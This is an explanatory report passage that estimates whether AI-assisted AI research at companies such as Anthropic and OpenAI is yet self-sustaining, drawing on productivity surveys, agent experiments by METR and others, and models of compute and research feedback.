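Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. Even if Claude did its 26% instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast.

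Open-ended research remains harder for AI systems than engineering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two case studies can't establish a general limit, and newer models may do better.

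Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the feedback is strong enough for progress to accelerate with no growth in staff or chips. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which one point corresponds to roughly 15% more effective compute. If r is 1, a one-point improvement must raise research productivity by at least 15% to be self-sustaining. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

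The actual figure appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly found any gain from AI in engineering work. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9% per point.

Even 9% is probably too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold, and people may overestimate how much AI helps them. Also, speeding up staff doesn't speed up every part of research. If labour makes up a third of the input, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

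However, the threshold is just as uncertain as the estimate. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, while research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%. The 9% is also an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The evidence therefore suggests, but not strongly, that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026.

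Looking at one company could also miss part of the feedback. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that improvements shared between organisations can make progress across the industry self-amplifying even when no single organisation's progress is. In the same model, progress can be fast without being self-amplifying, and self-amplification can begin before anyone notices an acceleration. A rapid rise in benchmark scores is therefore weak evidence about whether progress is self-amplifying.

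METR tested more directly what additional AI labour achieves by paying for agents to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns fell much less as spending grew. This suggests that today's agents quickly use up the easy ideas, though the agents' results come from a single run on one task.

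If agents improve only some parts of the training process, the other parts will limit the overall gain. Suppose two parts each use half the compute, and AI cuts the compute for one of them to almost nothing. Training becomes at most twice as efficient, however much that part improves. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect spurts of growth, especially in work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster. They think an acceleration limited to AI research, software and mathematics is more likely in the near term than one that also covers most other work.
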